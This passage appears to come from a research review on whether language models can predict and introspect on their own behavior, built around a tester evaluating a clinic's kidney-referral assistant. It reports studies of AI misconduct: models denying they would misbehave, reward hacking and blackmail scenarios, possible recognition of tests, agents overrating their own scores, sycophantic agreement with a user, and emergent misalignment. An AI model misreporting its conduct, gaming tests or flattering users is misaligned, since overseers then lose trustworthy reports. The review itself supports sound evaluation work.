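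Much of the understatement came from models denying that they would misbehave at all. When the forbidden-tools scenario was only described to them, every model predicted zero for every condition. Telling models exactly how the test worked could make this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would engage in reward hacking 75 percent of the time, but its average prediction fell to zero when the question described the behavior as picking the wrong answer for points. One explanation is that models take "would you?" as a question about their principles and "how often would an AI agent?" as a request for an estimate. A tester who asks the clinic assistant how often it would miss a sick patient may run into the same problem.

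### Larger and newer models

On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models scored only 0.02 higher than smaller models when predicting their own behavior from a description. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest advantage remains possible. When shown the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller models scored 0.32. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behavior, but it also helped them predict the behavior of AI agents in general.

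Better behavior also makes some models harder to test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never resorted to blackmail or similar acts in 20 runs of each of 24 conditions. A prediction of zero was therefore correct, but the tester couldn't learn whether the models knew which conditions were more likely to lead them to such acts. The models might also have recognized the scenarios as tests, which the study had no way to check.

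In other studies, newer models predicted the quality of their work rather than whether they would behave harmfully. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate how well their finished programs would do on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, but Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. On one project, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both expected about 70 percent but scored 7 and 14.5 percent. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no favoritism when models, including Claude Opus 5.5, forecast how well their own research ideas would perform. So a model can overrate itself on one kind of question and rate itself fairly or too low on another, and a tester should measure the bias before correcting for it.

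Training a model on its own record creates a different problem, because it can change the behavior the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they would answer yes to various kinds of question, and the training also changed how the models answered. They measured how much more each model tended to agree with a statement when "yes" meant agreement than when "no" did. Training changed this gap by an average of 27 points for Llama 3.3 70B and about 5 for Gemma 4 31B. A tester therefore has to measure the behavior again after training, or the model may get credit for describing how it used to behave.

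### From rates to single edits

These results don't transfer directly to the kidney charts, because a model predicting a rate has to combine many decisions, while a model asked about one edited chart has to anticipate only one. In the evaluations with tools, the model also saw only how each situation began. To predict whether it would break an airline's rules, it had to foresee how a customer would respond over as many as 40 steps, so a wrong prediction might reflect the difficulty of forecasting a conversation more than a lack of self-knowledge.

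Outsiders may also do worse on single edits. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant text to exam questions and ran each model 20 times with it and 20 times without. Each model was fairly consistent in which questions the text affected, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the runs on one set of questions. But this pattern was almost unrelated from one model to another. The average behavior of other models would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of edits like these, which gives a model's self-predictions more room to beat an outsider's. It would probably be a better guide to the effect of a rise in creatinine, which should push most medical assistants in the same direction.

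For each edit to the kidney chart, the tester can therefore ask the assistant to predict how it would respond and how AI assistants in general would respond. The tester can also ask several other models to predict their own responses, and run those models on the same edited chart. The most useful edits are those where the other models' responses differ from the assistant's, because general knowledge of AI models is a poor guide to how the assistant will respond to them. The tester should choose these edits using one set of runs and score the predictions on another, because some of the differences in the first set will be due to chance.

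### Training an outside forecaster

The outsiders described so far could read about a model but had no training in predicting it. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to predict two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. They ran each model ten times on each prompt, then removed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each shortened version ten times. One forecaster learned to estimate, from the reasoning and answer in a single run on the full prompt, how much removing each part would reduce the chance of that answer. A second forecaster estimated how often the model would repeat its answer if run again.

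The table shows how well each method ordered the cases for Qwen3.5-2B, measured by rank correlation. The two larger models read the same runs without training.

| Predictor | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. When OLMo read its own runs without training, it did worse than the forecaster and both larger models, so having produced a run did not make it good at predicting what it would do next.

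The forecaster for OLMo scored 0.72 at predicting the effect of removing part of a prompt, and a version that never saw the model's reasoning scored 0.71. The forecaster therefore needed little more than prompts and answers to learn which parts mattered. Without the reasoning, the score for predicting whether the model would repeat its answer fell much further, from 0.57 to 0.32.

Forecasters did much worse on unfamiliar material. When Levy and colleagues trained one on two sets of problems and tested it on a third, its correlations for removals ranged from 0.37 to 0.65. Brief training on the third set raised them to between 0.64 and 0.85. A clinic with thousands of runs on edited charts could probably train a good forecaster of its assistant's referrals. The assistant's self-predictions would then be worth asking for only if they were more accurate than the forecaster's. The forecaster would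 have no such records to learn from for a situation that nobody can run.

The forecasters also weren't complete outsiders, because each began as a copy of the model it was learning to predict. Starting from random weights lowered the score for OLMo from 0.72 to 0.53, but this removed the forecaster's knowledge of language as well as any resemblance to the target. A fairer comparison would use a different trained model that learns from the same records, as Binder and colleagues did with cross-prediction.

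## Testing whether the model knows something only it can know

In cross-prediction, a model and an outsider learn from the same records of the model's behavior, and the tester compares how well each predicts what the model does next. If the model predicts itself better, it probably used information that isn't in the records. Binder and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and much of the later debate about whether language models can introspect responds to their results.

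### The cross-prediction experiment

On the kidney charts, with a second medical model as the outsider, the method would have five steps.

1. Record the assistant's decisions on thousands of charts and turn each one into a question about its reply, such as whether the reply would end in a vowel.
2. Train the assistant to answer these questions about itself.
3. Run the charts again, because the training may have changed some of the assistant's decisions, and train the outsider on the new records.
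4. Ask both models to predict the assistant's decisions on kinds of case that neither saw in training.
5. Swap the roles, so that the assistant tries to predict the second model.

If the assistant were simply the better forecaster, it would predict both models more accurately than the other model does. Forecasting skill therefore can't explain a result in which each model predicts itself more accurately than the other model does.

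Binder and colleagues ran this experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using about 30,000 training questions per model. The training prompts came from six sources, such as Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries to continue, and choices between raising prices and treating customers fairly. The test prompts came from six other sources, including lists of animals and choices between short-term and long-term gain. In both sets, the models predicted the same properties, including the second character of the reply, its first word, whether a number was even, and whether the model took the more wealth-seeking option. They had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

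Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, about what it would have scored by giving the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised this to 49.4 percent. The table shows the comparison with outsiders.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | Outsider's accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 17 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 13 points |

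GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one point.

The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model names "cat" as the next animal 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70 percent of the time. The models had been trained only on their single most likely answer, not on these percentages. Training on its own records cut Llama's average error in predicting the second-letter percentages from 23 to 9 points, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21. Llama improved less on other properties.

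### Changing the behavior

A model might have learned a fixed description of itself during training. To check, Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself, but they also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent.

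The predictions therefore changed with the behavior, at least partly. But an outsider that had seen the same 1,000 answers might have predicted some of the change too. Naphade and colleagues also showed that training on behavior alone can change a model's answers about its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to reply to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words, and it then got better at answering what its first or second word would be. They had limited its answers to the 50 words used in training, so it could succeed by giving the word it had learned for each prompt, regardless of the question. This shortcut would not have worked for GPT-4o, which was tested on new prompts and had to name properties of its answers.

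### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the mechanism. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", the model would internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, since a model can work out one word internally but probably not a whole movie review. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a movie review, or the length of a reply.

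Another failure is more worrying for a test that uses edits. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Llama had clearly learned something about when it changes its answers, but GPT-4o could learn just as much. Perhaps models change their answers mostly on hard questions, which any capable reader can recognize. Simulation would also have been harder here, because Llama would have had to work out its first answer and then its response to the challenge.

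### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama are very different systems. Similar models should predict each other better, and a model is most similar to itself. A model could therefore predict itself better than an unrelated model can, without having any special access to itself.

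They tested this on grammar with 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For a pair of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured each model's actual preference as

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's actual preferences, including its own. The comparison included near-twins, such as OLMo models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

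A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities better than those of unrelated models, but they matched the probabilities of closely related models about as well. After Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were, they found no detectable difference between matching a model's preferences to its own probabilities and matching them to another model's. They found the same when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

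These results are compatible with the cross-prediction experiment. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder's models also did poorly before training. The grammar task may also be poorly suited to self-simulation, because a model can judge which sentence is better without working out how likely it would be to write each one. But a model constantly chooses the next word, so the second null result is harder to explain this way.

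A near-twin of Llama could usually predict Llama's answer by simulating its own, because the two usually agree. A tester therefore has to compare them on cases where they disagree. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behavior comes close to such a test, since the changed model and its earlier version were near-twins and the researchers scored predictions only where the two gave different answers. The changed model's predictions matched its new answers better than its old ones. This is some evidence that resemblance between models doesn't explain the whole advantage, although the experiment did not train one near-twin to predict the other.

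### What the outsider may do

A cross-trained outsider can learn about the model only from records, but *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* allows outsiders any method that uses no more computation than the model's own. That paper responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it.

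Their example involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model writes a sentence about elephants and then uses that sentence to judge whether its temperature is high or low. The objection is that anyone could make the same judgment from the same sentence, so the model doesn't need any knowledge that only it has.

In a test of four GPT and Gemini models, models asked to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was, and models asked for a factual sentence reported a low one. When the models judged only sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures, they did no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own settings than other models were at judging them.

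Applied strictly, this standard would rule out almost any self-prediction that a tester can check. An outsider who can run the clinic's assistant can enter the edited chart and read the decision, which takes about as much effort as asking the assistant to predict it and is more reliable. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* cites Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, which makes sense only if the outsider is not allowed to run the model.

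The right outsider to compare the model with depends on the purpose of the test. If self-predictions are meant to help in situations that nobody can run, the right comparison is an outsider who learns from records, because an outsider would have only records in those situations.

### Simulating a choice and representing a state

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that introspection requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation of the model's own state. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states, but that doesn't mean the model represents them as its own. For example, nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a review is positive, even though the model uses internal states that respond to the review's tone.

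Self-simulation has the same gap, because the assistant could answer the question about vowels correctly without recognizing that "refer" is its own decision.

Singh and colleagues also show how simple an informed outsider can be. They re-examined an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs, such as when a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but the prompt gives Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly each answer registered inside the model, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from labeled examples. Gemma 3 27B predicted the correct group 48 percent of the time for the answer it had learned and 42 percent for the answer in the prompt.

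Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the codes the model assigns to two names, such as France and Rome, before it processes any text. The classifier was right 57 and 50 percent of the time without access to the false statement. The model's success was therefore no evidence that it could look at its own beliefs. A tester who asks the clinic's assistant how strongly it believes that a patient is ill needs a similar control, because a simple classifier might predict the measured strength from the creatinine value alone.

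In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey distinguishes self-modeling from introspection, which is access to a current internal state. If a model correctly says "If I were given this chart, I would refer her", Lindsey would call that self-modeling, because it is a fact about how the model behaves. He accepts that models model themselves better than they model other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think Binder's experiments show that a model is aware of its own processing.

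Lindsey's own method, concept injection, adds a pattern associated with a word, such as "dust", to a model's internal activity. He then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20 percent of the time. In 100 runs without an injection, it never reported one. This is better evidence that the model can access its current state, because nothing in the prompt reveals the word.

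Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting. They added a third condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a word, but left its internal activity alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too, and could not reliably distinguish it from a real injection when given the choice. The models may have been detecting that something was odd, rather than that someone had altered their internal activity. The researchers could not run the same check on Claude, because outsiders cannot inject concepts into it.

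### Reporting the weights behind a decision

By simulating itself, a model can learn what it would choose but not why. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models how heavily they weighed each factor in a decision. The clinic's assistant would be asked how much weight it gives creatinine compared with age.

They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. Options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. With each attribute value x scaled to run from 0 to 1, the character chose the option with the higher total:

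w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing either model the weights. They then inferred the weights each model was using from 50 new choices per character, and asked the model in separate contexts to state those weights.

| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
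| Reports after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports in the last row are about characters left out of the further training. That training also helped with characters for whom the models had learned no choices. For these characters, the correlation between the weights GPT-4o stated and the weights it used rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

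Common sense can't explain these results, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, since they never saw those choices in the same context. But Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the models with an outsider who had read Macbeth's 50 choices. That outsider could estimate the weights the same way the researchers did, and would probably do better than the models.

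They also don't show how the models did it. Training on the choices might have taught a model to choose as Macbeth would and, separately, to say what Macbeth cares about. Its reports would then be accurate without drawing on whatever produces its choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found evidence that a model can learn to make choices without learning to report accurately the weights behind them. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and tested it during training. After 1,000 steps, the weights it used correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it used. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices about equally well but never learned to report the new weights.

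The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the model, which processes text through a series of layers. In the version with accurate reports, information about the weights affected both choices and reports from earlier layers. They suspect the information has to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it. To test this, they forced the information into early layers by training only the first 10 to 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, and the model's reports became markedly more accurate.

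They also compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not, by measuring how much the same internal parts contributed to both choosing and reporting. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, with 1 meaning identical contributions. All the accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the others on the earlier one, so some of this difference could come from the extra training itself, a problem that the experiment on early layers doesn't have.

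Together, these results are the best sign so far that one internal source can drive both a model's choices and its descriptions of them. For a test of belief, that matters more than whether the model predicts its own choices better than an outsider does. A model can outperform an outsider by simulating itself, without reporting any reasons, and may fail to outperform one even when it reports its real reasons.

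### Reports that follow the examples in the prompt

Testers often include worked examples to show a model what kind of answer they want. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad (2026) asked whether such examples can change a model's report when the question stays the same.

Konrad used patterns of internal activity associated with joy, anger, fear and calm. The model had to predict how it would answer a question if one of these patterns, such as joy, had been added to its activity. In some runs, the prompt included four sample answers the model had produced under a different pattern, such as anger. The score is the prediction's word overlap with the wrong answer (anger) minus its overlap with the right one (joy), so a positive score means the prediction is closer to the wrong answer.

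| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four from the wrong pattern | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

In all three models, the wrong examples shifted the reports toward the wrong answer. The effect was smaller when the prompt included the examples' true source. When Konrad had the models falsely label the same examples as coming from the right pattern, Gemma and Llama moved toward the wrong answer, but Qwen did not.

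The shifts are small. The right answers would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so even Llama's reports moved only about 14 percent of the possible distance. The first row of the table shows that without examples, the reports were hardly closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. The models could barely predict how they would respond to the added patterns, so it isn't surprising that they borrowed from the examples. A model that predicts its own behavior well might be influenced less by them.

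Konrad's main point still holds. A report that depends on the model's internal state and one that depends only on the prompt can be equally accurate, and a tester who always uses the same prompt can't tell them apart. On the kidney charts, the tester can ask for the same prediction several times and change only the examples. One version can use the assistant's own past decisions, and another can use those of a more cautious assistant. If the tester states in the prompt whose decisions they are and the prediction still changes to match the examples, the assistant is relying on the examples more than on knowledge of itself.

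### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments that tested whether a model has an advantage in reporting on itself.

| Experiment | What the model predicts or reports | Trained to report on itself? | Comparison | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | Yes | A different model, trained on the same records | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
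| Binder and colleagues | Giving in to "Are you sure?" | Yes | A different model, trained on the same records | None |
| Song and colleagues | Grammar and word choice | No | Other models, including near-twins | None beyond similarity |
| *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* | Temperature | No | Other models reading the same text | None |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights behind choices | Not at first | The same model before training | Large, but no informed outsider |

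Training explains much of the disagreement. Models not trained to report on themselves showed no advantage on grammar or temperature, and Blandfort and Pawar found none when such models predicted how often they would misbehave. One partial exception is that models' own explanations gave predictors a small advantage. But training isn't sufficient, since Llama had no advantage in predicting when it would give in to a user.

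The task also seems to matter, since models did best where they could work out a short answer internally. Temperature is a poor test of any kind of self-knowledge, because it only affects how the software picks tokens once the model has produced its probabilities. Unless the prompt mentions the temperature, the model can only guess it from the text.

The choice of outsider could also change the result. Binder's outsiders came from different model families, or at least different generations, and none was nearly identical to the model it predicted, so part of the model's advantage in predicting itself may come from resemblance. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models explain their own internal features better than other models can. Singh and colleagues reply that they should, because another model first has to learn to read unfamiliar internal representations.

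A clinic could test whether its assistant has such knowledge by comparing the assistant's predictions of its own decisions with predictions from two other models. One would come from a different company. The other, a near-twin, would start from the same base model as the assistant but have slightly different later training, so that it refers some patients whom the assistant declines. Both would learn from the same edited charts and the assistant's decisions on them. The tester would then score all three models' predictions on new edits where the assistant and its near-twin decide differently. If the assistant beat only the other company's model, resemblance could explain its advantage. If it also beat the near-twin, it would have used something that neither the records nor a close resemblance could supply.

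## Training a model to predict its own behavior

Most of the models that beat an outsider at predicting their own behavior had first been trained on records of that behavior. A tester therefore has a reason to train the model first, but training makes a good score harder to interpret. Suppose the clinic trains its assistant on thousands of edited charts and their outcomes. The assistant may learn to describe what already drives its referrals. Or it may learn "this assistant refers patients above 1.2" as a fact, just as it could learn one about any other system. The training may also change that threshold, so that the assistant describes a rule it no longer follows.

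*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the problem. A model trained in the ordinary way on correct reports of a signal inside it learned to produce reports that bypassed the signal. Artificially changing the signal during training reduced this, presumably because a report that didn't depend on the signal would then often be wrong.

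### Finding behavior worth predicting

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for editing prompts. It takes its cases from ordinary use instead of planting hints, and it works in four stages.

1. Run a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out something unexpected that happens at least 30 percent of the time. Opus also writes a yes/no question that a classifier can use to check each response for the behavior.
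3. Have an Opus agent suggest causes and test them with 5 to 15 edits, running the model 30 times on each edited prompt.
4. Have a judge model check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation examined the coding mistake mentioned earlier. The code multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds a second number, so 10 and 2 produce whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs when the code called the two numbers "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it called them "a" and "b".

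Further edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma still made the mistake 93 percent of the time when given the function without the surrounding program, and 73 percent of the time when a comment explained what the two numbers did. The error rate was 57 percent with the names "upper" and "lower", and 20 percent with "range" and "offset". Names that suggest limits seem to mislead Gemma, even when it does the arithmetic correctly.

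The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues first tested how well an outside model could judge these claims. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that each claim about it was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labeled features.

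The table shows how often each predictor gave a true claim about Gemma a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

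None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an investigator to find it. Such a quirk can show up as activity that has nothing to do with the prompt. In ordinary behavior, the cause is already visible in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know whether it affects the response. The prose descriptions explicitly linked the cause to the response for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

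A tester who looked inside the clinic's assistant might have the same trouble. They could easily find activity related to creatinine and to kidney disease, but see no sign of whether one leads to the other or to a referral.

### Training on the experiments

The researchers then trained two models to judge claims about their own behavior, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Opus investigated the smaller model. The larger one investigated itself, so its improvement can't be due to help from a more capable investigator.

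Both models improved substantially on investigations left out of training, including some from an automated safety-testing tool that supplied none of the training conversations. On every set, the trained models came within 3 points of Opus 4.8 at ranking true claims above false ones. Opus had no training on either model's record.

A harder test used planted hints, which did not appear in the training data. In one version, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, a cue pointed to one answer to an exam question. The models had to predict whether removing the hint would substantially change how often they gave the same answer. The correct answer was yes half the time, so a model that always gave the same reply would score 50 percent. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

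| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered yes and the larger one nearly always answered no. After training, the larger model still answered yes too rarely, which limited its accuracy even though it had become better at ranking the cases. These gains are good evidence that the models learned more than a list of facts about particular prompts. But they may have learned how language models in general respond to edits, since Opus did better on three of the four tests without being trained on either model's behavior.

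Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers less accurate, because the trained models confidently described causes that were often wrong.

### When an outsider keeps up

To test whether a model had used anything beyond its record, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. Qwen predicted Llama about as well as Llama predicted itself, and the same was true with the models swapped. Binder and colleagues likewise found that a model was no better than another model at predicting when it would give in to "Are you sure?", although it was better at predicting its own short answers.

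Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result with the same two model families in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained both models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change if the hint were removed. To be exactly correct, a model had to predict both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

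| Predictor of Qwen3-8B | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same record | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

Part of this 25-point advantage may come from the models having to name the new answer. When the score measured only whether they correctly predicted if the answer would change, with changed and unchanged answers weighted equally, Qwen still led Llama by 16 points, 87 to 71.

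Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why they found no such advantage, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models need more data before it appears across such varied behavior. Another possible explanation is that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. Qwen can work out a one-letter answer internally, but it probably can't work out a whole explanation of a computer program and then check it for a particular mistake. If so, the assistant's advantage in predicting its own decision about a kidney referral should be much smaller when it writes a page of reasoning first than when it answers in one word.

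Resemblance could also account for some of the advantage. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B represent. Llama 3.1 8B's own descriptions scored 76 out of 100, those of its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77, and Qwen3-8B's scored 70. A close relative of Llama 3.1 8B therefore shared its advantage over Qwen on this task.

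### Predictions that follow a change in behavior

Both studies score a trained model's predictions against its behavior before training. This is a weakness because training has changed the model, so a correct prediction of what it would do now may be marked wrong.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, turned this problem into an experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change without a cue, and penalized it during the same training for departing from its original behavior. The training minimized

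error in self-predictions + λ × drift from original behavior

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the drift. The model's behavior still changed somewhat. The researchers then looked at cases where the old and new behavior called for different predictions.

The trained model's predictions favored its new behavior in 79 percent of such cases with exam hints, 82 percent with moral judgments about stories from Reddit, and 63 percent with predictions of whether the model would refuse a request when a prompt described the user's role. Every training label had described the old behavior, so the model can't have learned these predictions by memorizing its old behavior. Self-simulation would produce this result, because a model that works out its current choice doesn't need new labels when its behavior changes.

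The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty. The model's behavior then drifted much further, and its predictions fitted the old behavior better than the new. The researchers also replaced some labels with random errors. The predictions followed current behavior when at least 70 percent of the labels agreed with it, but became inaccurate at 60 percent or below.

Yet the effect persisted when every label came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's original labels only 53 percent of the time. Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 percent. Random errors in the labels may weaken the effect more than another model's consistent differences do. Guo and colleagues also tested different training speeds and found evidence against their explanation, so agreement with the labels is probably not the full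 explanation.

Another comparison used a near-twin of the changed model, a fresh copy of the original Qwen trained on the changed model's answers and correct predictions. This copy correctly predicted the changed model's behavior 78.5 percent of the time, while the changed model correctly predicted its own about 88 percent of the time. This is better evidence than a comparison with an unrelated model that resemblance alone doesn't explain the changed model's advantage.

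But the near-twin's predictions matched its own behavior better than the behavior it was trained to predict. It may have been simulating itself instead of using the record. The same could have happened when Li and colleagues trained Llama on Qwen's record. A cross-trained model's accuracy can therefore underestimate what a careful reader could learn from the same data, and a forecaster that cannot simulate its own answer would be a useful comparison.

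Evidence from inside the models supports a link between choosing and predicting. The researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how this changed the model's answer and its self-prediction. Across the places where they did this, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without a penalty.

The link also extended to newly learned behavior. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without asking it how a hint would affect those answers. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5 percent of the time on those questions and 79.8 percent on new questions. These experiments trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, so they don't show that practice predicting the effect of nurses' remarks would help the clinic's assistant predict the effect of a blood value.

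### How far the practice carries over

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let another model predict their answers to a changed question. In one example, the user suggested that it was fine for a woman to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning and agreed with it, but did not acknowledge that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that it would normally call the act unacceptable, added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still agreed.

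The training improved predictions by about 35 points across questions with planted cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a reader could detect 87 percent of influential cues, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions and to kinds of cue the model had not seen in training.

Training helped much less with more varied edits, such as reversing a question or asking it about something else, and improved predictions by only about 2 points. In two of the four sets of questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, so a reader could predict them better without the reasoning. Training can therefore raise a score by making behavior easier to predict, even if the model is no better at describing it. Hase and Potts trained separately on planted cues and varied edits, and saw no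 transfer between the two.

Even a small change in the type of cue affected how much training helped. For Qwen3-235B, the score on cues that favored an answer rose from 34 to 72 after training, but the score on cues that counted against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53 to 57. An assistant that has learned to report the effect of "The nurse suspects kidney disease" may therefore do badly at reporting the effect of "The nurse doubts that this is kidney disease".

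Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict rates did not improve its predictions from exact test items, and training it on single prompts did not improve its predictions of rates. Training transferred more broadly in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that varied training cases help. However, their models predicted the effects of edits and did not have to write revealing reasoning.

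### Models trained into and out of harmful behavior

Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves also change.

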